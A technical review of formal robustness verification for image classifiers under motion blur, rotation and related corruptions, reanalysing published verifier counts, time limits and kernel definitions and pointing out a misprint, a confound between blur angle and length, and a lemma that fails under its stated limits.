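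A single neighbourhood certificate covers motion blur at every angle and strength that fits in the window, whereas Brückner and Lomuscio need a separate query for each kernel. This generality would be valuable if the proofs were easier to get. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* presents a later framework that treats the kernel's entries as unknowns. A section further on compares its results with Brückner and Lomuscio's.

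### Rotation and scaling need approximate sets

Rotating an image by an angle θ also involves only one unknown, but the rotated versions don't lie on a straight line. To find the new value of a pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, a program turns the position backwards to

(u cos θ + v sin θ, −u sin θ + v cos θ).

This point usually falls between four pixels of the original, and the program averages them, giving nearer pixels more weight. As θ grows, the pixel's value follows a curve, with a kink whenever the point crosses into a new group of four. Scaling has a similar effect, because the program divides the position by the unknown scale factor. Each pixel follows a different curve, so a change of variable that straightens one will not straighten the rest.

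Verifiers handle this by enclosing each curve between simpler bounds. Suppose a bright dot passes over a pixel as the image turns, so that the pixel's value rises steadily from 0 to 0.9 and falls back at the same rate. A single straight line above this curve can't pass below the peak, so its average height is at least 0.9, twice the curve's average of 0.45. An upper bound made of two lines that meet at the peak matches the curve exactly. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses bounds of this second type.

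The method computes the pixel's value at sample angles and fits straight-line bounds to the samples. The curve might still cross a bound between two samples, so the method also computes a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast the gap between curve and bound can change. Suppose the gap is 0.05 in the middle of an interval 0.2 degrees wide and can change by at most 0.2 per degree. It can shrink by at most 0.02 between the middle and either end, so it stays at 0.03 or more. Where this calculation can't rule out a crossing, the method shifts the bound outwards until it can.

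On a convolutional MNIST network, using two lines instead of one raised the share of images certified against 10-degree rotation from 20 to 48 per cent. Approximate sets can also include images that the transformation cannot produce, which leads to false counterexamples. For a two-layer network and a small shear (a sideways slant), single lines gave 10 robust and 40 non-robust verdicts on 50 images, and the tighter bounds gave 13 and 37. Both enclosures contain every image that a shear in the range can produce. If both runs used the same 50 images, at least three of the counterexamples found with single lines were therefore images that no shear in the range could produce. The exact encoding of blur rules out false counterexamples of this kind.

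Another way to gain precision, besides piecewise bounds, is to split the range of angles into many narrow intervals. Batten and colleagues avoid this because each interval requires another run of the verifier. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) do it in *Certified geometric robustness* with their tool, Super-DeepG. Each curve is nearly straight within an interval, so they use a single line above it and a single line below. A graphics processor handles all the pixels in parallel.

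For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, Super-DeepG certified 86 of 100 images when it split the range into 6-degree intervals, compared with 91 for the method of Batten and colleagues. With 1-degree intervals it certified 98, which is every image the network classifies correctly without rotation. It took 0.40 seconds per image, against a published 28.3 seconds for the older method. These times are not directly comparable, because Cohen and colleagues could not run the older code and the published time comes from different hardware. The gain from 86 to 98 came only from using smaller intervals.

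Brückner and Lomuscio keep the direction of the motion blur fixed within each query, because letting it vary continuously would raise the same difficulty as rotation. Their certificates at 45° and 90° therefore don't cover the directions in between.

### What strength means

The length of the movement is fixed too, although the word "strength" can suggest otherwise. If P is the kernel for the full blur, then A = P − B, and the formula for the kernel becomes K(z) = (1 − z)B + zP. Applied to an image, this gives

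I ∗ K(z) = (1 − z)I + z(I ∗ P).

This is the haze formula with the fully blurred image in place of the haze colour. At z = 0.5, the result is an even mix of the sharp and blurred images, with the sharp edges still visible at half their contrast. A camera would record something similar if it stayed still for half the exposure and swept along the whole path during the other half. This image differs from the one a camera would record if it moved half as far.

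Replacing the length of the movement with a blending strength makes the motion blur problem linear, but it changes which pictures are in the set, unlike the new variable that made the contrast formula linear in the previous section. The table shows how much light from a single pixel of value 1 ends up at each distance along the smear.

| Blur | Centre | 1 or 2 pixels away | 3 or 4 pixels away |
|---|---|---|---|
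| Size 5, z = 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Size 9, z = 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Size 9, z = 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A size-9 kernel always gives near and far pixels the same weight, z/9, whereas a size-5 kernel gives the far pixels zero weight. The two families overlap only at z = 0, where the image is sharp. A certificate for size 9 therefore covers no size-5 blur, even though size-5 blur is shorter.

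A network can pass at size 9 and fail at size 5. For example, a toy classifier might recognise the dot as long as the pixel beside it stays below 0.15. Under size-9 blur that pixel never exceeds 0.11, so the classifier is robust at every strength. Under size-5 blur the pixel equals z/5, so it reaches 0.15 at z = 0.75 and the classifier fails from there on.

A certificate for strengths up to 0.8 also covers strengths up to 0.4, because each query starts from z = 0. A certificate for one size doesn't cover smaller sizes, except in the neighbourhood method, where a 9 × 9 window contains the 5 × 5 window with the same centre.

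The simplest way to cover several blur lengths with the newer method is to run one query per kernel size. This is feasible because kernel sizes are whole numbers no larger than the image, which is also why Pei and colleagues could check each smoothing size in turn. Another option is to combine sizes in one query, because the proof of linearity holds for any number of unknowns: K = A₁z₁ + A₂z₂ + … + B. An engineer could give sizes 3, 5, 7 and 9 a strength each, limit the four strengths to a total of 1, and cover every such mixture at once. Brückner and Lomuscio report experiments with only one unknown, and with four the verifier would have to split a four-dimensional range.

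## What do the counts show across angles, sizes and strengths?

Brückner and Lomuscio ran a separate query for every combination of image, kernel and maximum strength. They used four sets of networks and images, six corruptions, four kernel sizes (3, 5, 7 and 9) and five maximum strengths (0.2 to 1.0). The corruptions were motion blur in four directions, sharpening, and box blur, which averages every pixel in a square window. All 23,640 queries ended in a proof or a counterexample, each within its 1,800-second limit. The conference version gives the counts for two of the four sets, and an appendix to the preprint gives the others.

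| Set | Networks | Images | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| mnist_fc | Three, with 2, 4 and 6 layers of 256 ReLUs | The same 15 digits for each | 45 |
| resnet18 | One, with 11.7 million parameters | 50 from CIFAR-10 | 50 |
| oval21 | Three small convolutional networks | 10 from CIFAR-10 for each | 30 |
| sri_resnet_a | One, with eight ReLU layers | 72 from CIFAR-10 | 72 |

Each case pairs one image with one network. This matters most for the MNIST set, which has 45 cases but only 15 different images, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), which describes three of the four sets. The teams that proposed these sets for the competition used pixel noise in their queries, and the oval21 team tuned the amount of noise for each image to make every query hard. Brückner and Lomuscio kept the images but replaced the noise with blur, so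 this tuning does not carry over.

The counts include only images that the network classifies correctly when they are sharp. The share of cases proved robust is therefore higher than certified accuracy, which is measured over all test images. For example, if ResNet18 classified 90 per cent of all test images correctly and 34 per cent of those were proved robust, its certified accuracy would be about 31 per cent.

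### The largest kernels at full strength

The counts differ most at size 9 with strengths up to 1. Each count in the table is the number of cases that the verifier proved robust. The verifier found a counterexample for each of the others.

| Corruption | mnist_fc (of 45) | resnet18 (of 50) | oval21 (of 30) | sri_resnet_a (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur (0°) | 26 | 19 | 13 | 34 |
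| Diagonal, top right to bottom left (45°) | 16 | 17 | 11 | 21 |
| Horizontal (90°) | 36 | 17 | 18 | 37 |
| Diagonal, top left to bottom right (135°) | 13 | 21 | 14 | 21 |
| Box blur | 9 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Sharpening | 43 | 40 | 26 | 58 |

Box blur does the most damage in all four sets. At size 9, it averages over 81 pixels, while motion blur averages over 9. The box blur window is then almost a third as wide as an MNIST image.

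Sharpening does the least damage, although it can change pixels as much as blur does. The size-9 sharpening kernel has a centre weight of 1 + z and gives each of 40 neighbours a weight of −z/40, so the new value of a pixel is

pixel + z × (pixel − average of its neighbours).

Box blur has the opposite effect, moving each pixel towards the average of its window. If a pixel of 0.6 has surroundings that average 0.4, full box blur turns it into 0.4 and full sharpening turns it into 0.8. Both change the pixel by 0.2, but blurring removes its contrast with the surroundings while sharpening doubles it. Brückner and Lomuscio explain the difference similarly, saying that blurring loses information, while sharpening emphasises texture and can strengthen edges.

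Sharpening produced counterexamples for 14 of the 72 sri_resnet_a cases and 10 of the 50 ResNet18 cases. Four of those 10 ResNet18 images already fail at strengths up to 0.2. With every kernel Brückner and Lomuscio tried, three to six of the 50 ResNet18 images fail within that range, which suggests that a few images lie so close to a class boundary that almost any change moves them across it.

### Size and strength work together

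The next table shows the percentage of queries that ended in a proof, combining the four motion blur directions and all four sets. Each entry covers 788 queries. The sri_resnet_a set has the most weight because it has the most cases.

| Kernel size | Up to 0.2 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.6 | Up to 0.8 | Up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 | 94 | 90 | 86 | 84 |
| 5 | 95 | 89 | 82 | 74 | 69 |
| 7 | 94 | 87 | 77 | 64 | 53 |
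| 9 | 93 | 86 | 71 | 54 | 42 |

Kernel size matters little at low strength. The drop from size 3 to size 9 is 3 percentage points when the strength stays below 0.2, and 42 points when it can reach 1. This follows from the blending formula, since at strength 0.2 the picture is still 80 per cent sharp image. At full strength none of the sharp image remains, so how much detail survives depends on the length of the smear.

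The finding that nearly all cases are robust at low strength is therefore weaker than it sounds, because in those pictures a sharp copy of the object is still plainly visible under a faint smear. The cases at the bottom right of the table are closest to what people usually mean by a blurred photograph, and the networks fail in more than half of them.

Larger kernels can do less harm than smaller ones at partial strength. With box blur up to 0.6, the verifier proved 35 ResNet18 cases at size 5 and 38 at size 7. With box blur up to 0.4, it proved 59, 61 and 63 sri_resnet_a cases at sizes 5, 7 and 9. This is possibly because a wide blur adds a nearly even grey, while a narrower one adds a displaced copy of the object's edges, which may interfere more with classification. Brückner and Lomuscio did not test this explanation.

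They also conclude that kernel size and strength affect the results much more than network size does. The counts are compatible with that, since ResNet18 is by far the largest network and its results resemble those of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks. But the networks also differ in training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. The developers of oval21 trained its networks to resist pixel noise, while the developers of sri_resnet_a trained theirs on adversarial examples.

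Network size does affect the running time. The tables give a time for each group of queries, apparently the total in seconds. If so, an MNIST query took about 2 seconds on average and a ResNet18 query between 75 and 300 seconds, well below the limit of 1,800. The longest ResNet18 times occur below full strength. For box blur of size 9, the total rises to 14,980 seconds at a maximum strength of 0.6 and then falls to 7,911 at 1.0, where 40 of the 50 images have counterexamples. Venus also runs an adversarial attack, and when failures are common, the attack can settle a query before the verifier has to search for a proof.

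### Checks that a reader can make

For a given kernel, raising the maximum strength enlarges the perturbation set, so the set for strengths up to 0.4 contains the set for strengths up to 0.2. Without timeouts, the number of proofs therefore cannot increase as the maximum strength rises. The three verdict counts in each cell should also add up to the number of cases.

The published tables contain 96 series of five strengths (four sets, six corruptions, four sizes), and 95 of them satisfy both rules. The exception is box blur of size 3 on sri_resnet_a. Its entry for strengths up to 0.2 is 39/3/0, meaning 39 proofs, 3 counterexamples and no timeouts. These add up to 42 instead of 72, and the next entry has 63 proofs, but the count cannot rise from 39. Changing 39 to 69 would fix both problems, so it is probably a misprint. This does not affect the motion blur results.

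Sets for different kernel sizes or directions do not nest, so the rise from 35 to 38 proofs for ResNet18 is legitimate.

Nesting also allows a reader to extract more from the counts than a single percentage. For 135° blur of size 9 on the MNIST set, the numbers of proofs are 42, 35, 26, 20 and 13. The drops between them show where each case first fails:

| Strength at which the first failure occurs | Cases |
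|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 7 |
| No failure up to 1.0 | 13 |

This is a coarse version of the failure thresholds that Paterson and colleagues computed for haze. The failures are spread over the whole range, so these networks don't suddenly stop working at any one strength. The nine cases in the third row fail somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, but the network may classify the same digits correctly again at 0.7, because a counterexample shows a failure at only one strength.

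The comparison with the older neighbourhood method has a smaller inconsistency in its running times. Four groups of queries contain one timeout each, and each of these groups took about 7,200 seconds longer than a group with none. The time limit there seems to have been two hours, although the stated limit is half an hour. A longer limit would have favoured the older method, which still proved none of the queries.

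### Angle or length?

Brückner and Lomuscio take the MNIST counts as evidence that robustness depends heavily on the angle of the blur. At size 9 and full strength, the three networks together pass 36 of 45 cases for horizontal blur, 26 for vertical blur, and 16 and 13 for the two diagonals. They describe this as a hidden weakness to movement along particular axes, and report that it is less pronounced on the other datasets.

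The diagonal kernels also produce a longer smear. A kernel of size 9 has nine pixels in a line at any angle, but the distance between the centres of the end pixels is 8 pixel widths for a horizontal or vertical line and 8 × √2, or about 11.3, for a diagonal. The experiment therefore changes angle and length together, and longer blur is harder in any direction.

The published counts are enough to separate the two, at least roughly. A diagonal kernel of size 7 is 6 × √2, or about 8.5, long, which is close to the length of 8 for a straight kernel of size 9. The table adds up the counts for the two straight directions and for the two diagonal ones, all at full strength.

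| Set | Straight, size 9 (length 8) | Diagonal, size 9 (length 11.3) | Diagonal, size 7 (length 8.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mnist_fc (of 90) | 62 | 29 | 52 |
| resnet18 (of 100) | 36 | 38 | 40 |
| oval21 (of 60) | 31 | 25 | 31 |
| sri_resnet_a (of 144) | 71 | 42 | 58 |
| All (of 394) | 200 | 134 | 181 |

Diagonal kernels have 66 fewer proofs than straight kernels of the same size, but only 19 fewer at nearly equal length. The gap disappears between diagonals of size 5 (length 5.7), which have 248 proofs, and straight kernels of size 7 (length 6), which have 239. Diagonals of size 7 have 181. A diagonal kernel is longer than a straight one of the same size, so most of the apparent weakness to diagonal blur is a weakness to longer blur.

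The match is imperfect because a shorter kernel also spreads the light over fewer pixels. At full strength, a size-7 kernel leaves a seventh of each pixel's light in place and a size-9 kernel leaves a ninth, which favours the diagonals. Direction may therefore still have some effect, especially for MNIST, where 10 of the 33 missing proofs are still missing after the adjustment.

Kernels made with *fspecial*, MATLAB's function for creating image filters, would avoid the problem. The user sets the length and angle of a movement separately, so a nine-pixel movement at 45° extends only about 6.4 pixels sideways and 6.4 upwards. Brückner and Lomuscio's encoding accepts any fixed kernel as the full blur, so they could have used such kernels without changing the method.

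The MATLAB function also defines 0° as horizontal, while Brückner and Lomuscio's 0° kernel is vertical. Their table therefore shows that the MNIST networks are most robust to horizontal blur, but a reader who assumes the MATLAB convention will conclude that they are most robust to vertical blur. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* also uses 0° for horizontal. Its counts of robust cases for fixed-angle blur are lowest at 45° with all three of its verifiers, as one would expect if length affected those results too.

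### How much can 45 cases show?

Length cannot explain differences between the two straight directions or between the two diagonals. On the MNIST set, horizontal blur is easier to verify than vertical blur at size 9, with 36 proofs to 26. The diagonals differ most clearly at size 5, with 41 proofs at 45° and 31 at 135°. The diagonal gap may come from handwriting, because many people's digits lean to the right, so 45° blur runs along their strokes and 135° blur runs across them. No one has tested this explanation on these networks.

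Each verdict is exact for its own image, but the 15 digits are a sample, and another 15 would give different counts. A confidence interval indicates how far the share of proofs in the sample might be from the share among all the digits that these networks classify correctly. The textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows, for tests of language models, that this formula fails for small samples. When a system passes every case, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if failure were impossible. The MNIST networks passed all 45 cases for several of the weakest blurs.

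Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, among other methods. With c = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are

(p + c²/2n ± c√(p(1 − p)/n + c²/4n²)) / (1 + c²/n).

For 45 passes out of 45, this gives 92 to 100 per cent. Simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) support its use with small samples: the interval usually contains the true value about as often as it should, and in the worst combination tested, with only 11 cases, it still did so 89 per cent of the time. For the MNIST networks at size 9 and full strength, the intervals are wide:

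| Direction | Proofs (of 45) | Share | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical (0°) | 26 | 58% | 43 to 71% |
| Diagonal (45°) | 16 | 36% | 23 to 50% |
| Horizontal (90°) | 36 | 80% | 66 to 89% |
| Diagonal (135°) | 13 | 29% | 18 to 43% |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes 45 independent cases. A digit that one network misclassifies under blur is probably also hard for the other two. If all three networks always gave the same result, there would be only 15 independent cases, and the interval for vertical blur would widen to 34 to 79 per cent.

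Two directions may still differ even if their intervals overlap. Every direction uses the same digits and networks, so the relevant cases are those that pass in one direction and fail in the other. If direction made no difference, each of these cases would be equally likely to favour either direction. The tables give only totals, from which we can work out that the split between horizontal and vertical blur lies somewhere between 10 to 0 and 19 to 9. By chance alone, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 0 would occur about 0.2 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 19 to 9 about 9 per cent of the time.

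The gap between the diagonals at size 5 is better supported, since the same calculation gives between 0.2 and 3 per cent. At size 9, the counts are 16 and 13. A split as uneven as 3 to 0 would occur by chance one time in four, so these counts are no evidence that one diagonal is worse than the other.

The shared digits weaken all of these results. A gap of ten cases could come from four digits on which the networks agree, and if each digit were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. The size-5 comparison is also the most striking of several possible comparisons in the table.

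On CIFAR-10, at size 9 and full strength, horizontal blur is again easier to verify than vertical blur for oval21 (18 proofs to 13) and slightly easier for sri_resnet_a (37 to 34), but not for ResNet18 (17 to 19). The 135° blur has more proofs than the 45° blur for ResNet18 and oval21 and the same number for sri_resnet_a, so the diagonals show no consistent order. ResNet18's four counts range from 17 to 21 of 50, a spread that chance alone could explain. A table of verdicts for each image and network would allow a paired comparison and show whether the MNIST gaps come from many digits or only a few.

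## Do the verdicts depend on the verifier and on how blur is defined?

Brückner and Lomuscio settled every query with their one-parameter blur kernels, but they used only one verifier and gave it 30 minutes per query. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong et al., 2026) compared three verifiers with a 30-second limit and also tried wider definitions of blur. The choice of verifier and the definition of blur both change the counts a great deal.

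Their tool, VeriDou, also encodes blur as an extra layer in front of the classifier. It can pass the combined network to different verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which run on a GPU, and Venus, which runs on a CPU. Three of the five networks come from sets that Brückner and Lomuscio also used (mnist_fc, oval21 and sri_resnet_a). The other two classify photographs from CIFAR-100 and from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Each of the 14,340 instances combines a network, an image that it classifies correctly and a perturbation set. Of these instances, 8,400 use blur at a fixed angle, 3,240 use a range of angles and 2,700 use random kernels.

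### Three verifiers on the same blur

The comparison is simplest for the one-parameter kernel, which Duong and colleagues call "restricted". At 0° (horizontal here), each verifier received the same 300 instances.

| Verifier | Robust | Non-robust | Timed out | Possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 169 | 73 | 58 | 56.3 to 75.7% |
| NeuralSAT | 183 | 69 | 48 | 61.0 to 77.0% |
| Venus | 142 | 34 | 124 | 47.3 to 88.7% |

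The last column gives a range because the verifier did not determine whether the timed-out cases are robust. The lower end counts only the cases proven robust, and the upper end also counts every timed-out case as robust. For α,β-CROWN, the range is 169/300 to (169 + 58)/300.

The true share must lie in all three ranges. NeuralSAT has the highest lower bound and α,β-CROWN the lowest upper bound, so between 61.0 and 75.7 per cent of the instances are robust. At most 44 of the 300 remain open. Verdicts for each instance might reduce that number, because α,β-CROWN may have proved some of the cases that NeuralSAT left open.

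This calculation assumes that all three verifiers are sound, meaning they never report a false proof or a false counterexample. The lower end of the range depends on NeuralSAT alone. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN. They don't say how many of the 94 were false proofs. Without NeuralSAT's verdicts, the range is 56.3 to 75.7 per cent.

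The cases on which Venus timed out include both robust and non-robust ones, so it would be wrong to count them all as failures or all as passes. α,β-CROWN found 73 counterexamples and Venus only 34, so at least 39 of these cases are non-robust. NeuralSAT found 183 proofs and Venus 142, so at least 41 are robust.

The paper's supplement counts them as failures. It divides the number of proofs by the number of instances and calls the result "robustness accuracy", which is 56.3 per cent for α,β-CROWN at 0°. With Venus, the figure for the same networks and images would be 47.3 per cent.

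The angle of the blur (or the length of the smear, which can change with it) almost certainly affects how many instances are robust. At 45°, the true share is between 52.0 and 65.0 per cent. The upper limit comes from α,β-CROWN, which found counterexamples for 105 of the 300 instances. At 75°, the share is between 64.3 and 75.7 per cent, and the lower limit comes from NeuralSAT, which proved 193 instances robust. These ranges barely overlap, yet Duong and colleagues describe the results as stable across angles and infer that robustness is not tied to specific geometric properties.

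### What a timeout means

A timeout means that one verifier, with particular settings and hardware, did not settle a case within the time limit. The verifier, settings, hardware and time limit can all change while the classifier stays the same.

The time limit has the most obvious effect on the verdicts. Venus took at least 75 seconds on average for Brückner and Lomuscio's ResNet18 queries, so a 30-second limit would have stopped many of them before they finished.

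The share of queries a verifier settles also depends on its settings. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, by the same group as VeriDou, ran α,β-CROWN on one-parameter motion blur in two modes, one that splits the input range and one that splits neurons. At 0°, it settled 77 per cent of the queries by splitting the input range and 65 per cent by splitting neurons. NeuralSAT, which chooses between the two automatically, settled 96 per cent. On low-pass filters, which smooth a sound or heart recording much as blur smooths a picture, α,β-CROWN settled 95 per cent by splitting the input range and 39 per cent by splitting neurons.

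These comparisons don't show that NeuralSAT is the better tool. Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, who worked on VeriDou, also develop NeuralSAT, so they may have known better how to configure it. In VNN-COMP 2026, where each team chose its own tool's settings, α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT fourth.

Even the way a network is written can cause a verifier to time out. One benchmark in the competition, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. Ladner and colleagues explain that this makes the same property harder to verify. A verifier can therefore prove the original network robust and time out on the rewritten one.

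Under the competition's rules, a timeout scores zero, as does a crash or an "unknown". A right answer scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. Tools get no bonus for speed, and the organisers allow for the time they need to start up. They then scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, however many instances the benchmark contains.

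Duong and colleagues call their 30-second limit sufficient for modern verifiers and typical of the competition, but the 2026 limit for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks is 100 seconds per instance. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which may total at most six hours, so a benchmark with 200 instances can allow an average of at most 108 seconds each. Even with 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 pixel-noise queries undecided in one test.

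### Letting each kernel entry vary

The one-parameter kernel covers only one direction, and it can't describe an uneven smear because its entries all change together. Duong and colleagues wanted to remove both limits.

Their "universal" kernel starts from the identity kernel and adds a separate unknown to each chosen entry:

K = Id + Z, where each entry zᵢⱼ of Z has its own lower and upper limit.

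To cover the directions from 0° to 45° with a 5 × 5 kernel, they free every position that a line crosses as it turns from horizontal to the diagonal running from top left to bottom right. (Brückner and Lomuscio call that diagonal 135°.)

```
z   0    0    0   0
z   z    0    0   0
z   z   1+z   z   z
0   0    0    z   z
0   0    0    0   z
```

The eleven z's are separate unknowns, each between 0 and 1/5. The printed example omits the 1 in the centre, but the definition and the layer VeriDou builds both include it.

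A kernel with a single 1 away from the centre shifts an image without blurring it. The universal kernel therefore produces the original image plus shifted copies, each at up to a fifth of full brightness. These shifted copies become the weights of VeriDou's extra layer.

The "dual" set also adds noise to either half of the pixels or all of them. The noise can raise or lower each affected pixel's value by up to 0.04, about ten of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. When it covers all 3,072 values in a small colour photograph, those values and the eleven kernel entries give the verifier 3,083 unknowns instead of one.

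These are the results for α,β-CROWN at 0°:

| Perturbation set | Robust | Non-robust | Timed out | Possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 169 | 73 | 58 | 56.3 to 75.7% |
| Universal | 135 | 120 | 45 | 45.0 to 60.0% |
| Dual, half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 | 25.0 to 45.7% |
| Dual, all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 | 16.7 to 31.3% |

The last set has thousands of unknowns but the fewest timeouts. Adding unknowns makes proofs harder to find, but it also creates more counterexamples, and a verifier can stop as soon as it finds one.

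Duong and colleagues conclude that networks that seem robust under existing tests become vulnerable under dual perturbations, and they warn against overconfident safety conclusions. They report that the dual set typically gives three times as many counterexamples as the restricted one, and eight times as many with Venus. The eightfold rise is mostly due to Venus finding few counterexamples in the restricted set. At 75°, Venus went from 23 counterexamples to 190, but α,β-CROWN had already found 73 in the restricted set, and 190 is 2.6 times that number.

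A threefold rise is still large. Whether it reveals a weakness to blur depends on what the added pictures look like.

### How much brighter can the pictures become?

The universal kernel's weights need not sum to one, unlike those of a blur kernel. In the 5 × 5 example, the identity contributes 1 and the eleven unknowns contribute up to 11 × 1/5 = 2.2, so the sum can be anything from 1 to 3.2.

A plain grey area with a value of 0.3 can therefore rise to 0.96, which is almost white. An area at 0.5 can reach 1.6, which is brighter than white, because VeriDou's layer doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 1. If the unknowns lie only along a horizontal line of s pixels and each is at most 1/s, they add up to at most 1, so the picture can become up to twice as bright, whatever the kernel size.

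*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* warns that giving kernel entries separate unknowns does not guarantee that they sum to one and "might return some spurious solutions". Its own test used an even looser set, in which every pixel had an independent range. With this set, NeuralSAT's results at 0° went from 386 robust, 133 non-robust and 21 timed out to all 540 non-robust, and the study dismissed those counterexamples as spurious. VeriDou's universal set is much tighter, since the same eleven numbers control every pixel, but its counterexamples still need checking before they are counted as failures under blur.

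### A wider set that leaves out blur

Duong and colleagues prove a lemma that the universal kernels contain all the restricted ones, which would mean that a universal certificate also covers ordinary motion blur. But the lemma does not mention limits on the unknowns, and it fails under the limits in the example.

Full horizontal blur of size 5 has a centre weight of 1/5, so the unknown added to the identity kernel's centre weight of 1 must be −4/5. The proof of the lemma uses this value, but the example allows only values from 0 to 1/5. Those values keep the centre weight at 1 or above, although blur of any strength above zero lowers it below 1.

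The two sets of pictures share only the original, because with these limits a universal kernel never darkens a pixel and blur never increases the picture's total brightness.

The row of three pixels from the earlier example, (0, 0.9, 0), shows how this affects a certificate. The toy classifier reports a dot if the centre exceeds the left pixel by more than 0.2. Under a universal kernel of size 3 with unknowns between 0 and 1/3, the centre stays at 0.9 or above and the left pixel at 0.3 or below. The smallest margin is

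0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4,

so the classifier is robust. Yet it fails under ordinary blur once the strength reaches 7/9. The universal certificate is valid, but it does not cover the case that people would expect it to cover.

The 169 and 135 proofs are for two different sets, and the second happens to be harder for these networks, so the fall is not evidence that the old certificates missed weaknesses to blur. The steps from universal to dual are easier to interpret, because the noise can be zero and each set does contain the one before.

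The lemma would be true if the limits were wide enough for the centre unknown to go down to −4/5. The set would then include full blur, but it would also include kernels whose weights sum to only 1/5, which make the picture nearly black.

A better repair is to set the centre weight to one minus the sum of the others. For horizontal blur of size 5, the four other weights can each vary between 0 and 1/5, which keeps the centre between 1/5 and 1. The set contains full blur and many uneven smears, and none of them brightens the picture. The layer remains linear, and each unknown still has an independent range. Running this version would show how much of the fall in proofs comes from uneven smears and how much from added light.

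The repair is more complicated for a range of angles. Ten weights of up to 1/5 each can add up to 2, which would make the centre weight −1, so the verifier would need an extra condition on the sum of the ten weights.

### The similarity filter

Duong and colleagues partly answer the objection about brightness. When they compare networks, they count a counterexample only if it looks similar enough to the original. They measure this with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people. Identical pictures score 0, and the cut-off is 0.4. Most of the counterexamples score below 0.3.

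Even with this filter, the dual set produced counterexamples for 24 per cent of the oval21 instances and for 65 to 99 per cent on the other four networks. The figure for oval21 may be lower because its networks were trained against pixel noise. The paper also shows blurred pictures from restricted sets that a verifier had proved robust, next to dual counterexamples for the same images. The blurred pictures look more altered.

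This is good evidence that the networks make mistakes close to ordinary images. But a picture can look like the original even if blur could not produce it, as pixel-noise counterexamples do. Every counterexample comes with the values of its unknowns, so a more direct check would be to add up the kernel entries and see how much light each counterexample adds.

The filter may not apply to the counts by angle. The three verdicts there always add up to 300, so no cases are left over that could be counterexamples the filter rejected.

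A further experiment separates the effect of the kernel from that of the noise. With noise of up to 0.01 and no kernel, the verifier found counterexamples for none of the CIFAR-100 instances and 20 per cent of those from TinyImageNet. Adding kernel entries of up to 0.1 raised these shares to 85 and 70 per cent. Increasing the noise to 0.04 then added only 3 to 12 percentage points on each of the five networks. The kernel therefore accounts for most of the counterexamples, so it matters more whether it blurs the picture or brightens it. With eleven free entries of up to 0.1, a picture can still become 2.1 times as bright.

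The main comparison may also understate the effect of noise alone. The stated noise limit is 0.04, but the shares for noise alone on mnist_fc, oval21 and CIFAR-100 (5, 5 and 0 per cent) match those in the further experiment at 0.01.

### Ranges of angles

For a range such as 0° to 30°, the restricted set mixes blur at 0°, 15° and 30°. Each direction has its own strength, and the strengths add up to at most 1. Setting two of them to zero leaves ordinary blur in the third direction, so the restricted set contains all three single-angle sets. An image robust to the whole set must also be robust at 30°, so the share of robust images can't be higher for the range than for 30° alone.

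In the published results, α,β-CROWN proved a larger share of instances robust for the range (189 of 270, or 70.0 per cent) than at 30° (148 of 300, or 49.3 per cent). Timeouts can't explain the difference. At least 93 of the 300 instances at 30° are non-robust (31.0 per cent). For the range, NeuralSAT proved 190 of the 270 instances robust, so at most 80 can be non-robust (29.6 per cent).

One possible reason is that the instances differ, since each range has 30 fewer than each single angle. At least 105 instances are non-robust at 45°, but at most 84 can be for the range from 30° to 60°, which includes 45°. If the 270 are the original 300 with 30 removed, at least 21 of those 30 would have to fail at 45°, which would make them unusually fragile. However, the supplement gives a top robust share of 63.7 per cent for the ranges with NeuralSAT, which matches 191 out of 300, not 191 out of 270,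 so the missing 30 may be cases that ran without producing a verdict.

The strengths may also differ. VeriDou gives the verifier an independent range for each unknown, and such ranges can't express the condition that the three strengths add up to at most 1. Limiting each strength to a third would satisfy the condition, but would also rule out full blur in any single direction. The mixture would then be an easier test than 30° blur alone, which would explain the higher share. Duong and colleagues don't state the limits they used, so the counts for ranges and for single angles shouldn't be compared.

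For angles from 0° to 30°, switching from the restricted to the universal set reduces α,β-CROWN's proofs from 189 to 98 and raises its counterexamples from 48 to 136. Duong and colleagues conclude from this that the restricted set misses counterexamples at intermediate angles. Their example kernel cannot support that conclusion, because it contains no ordinary blur at any angle.

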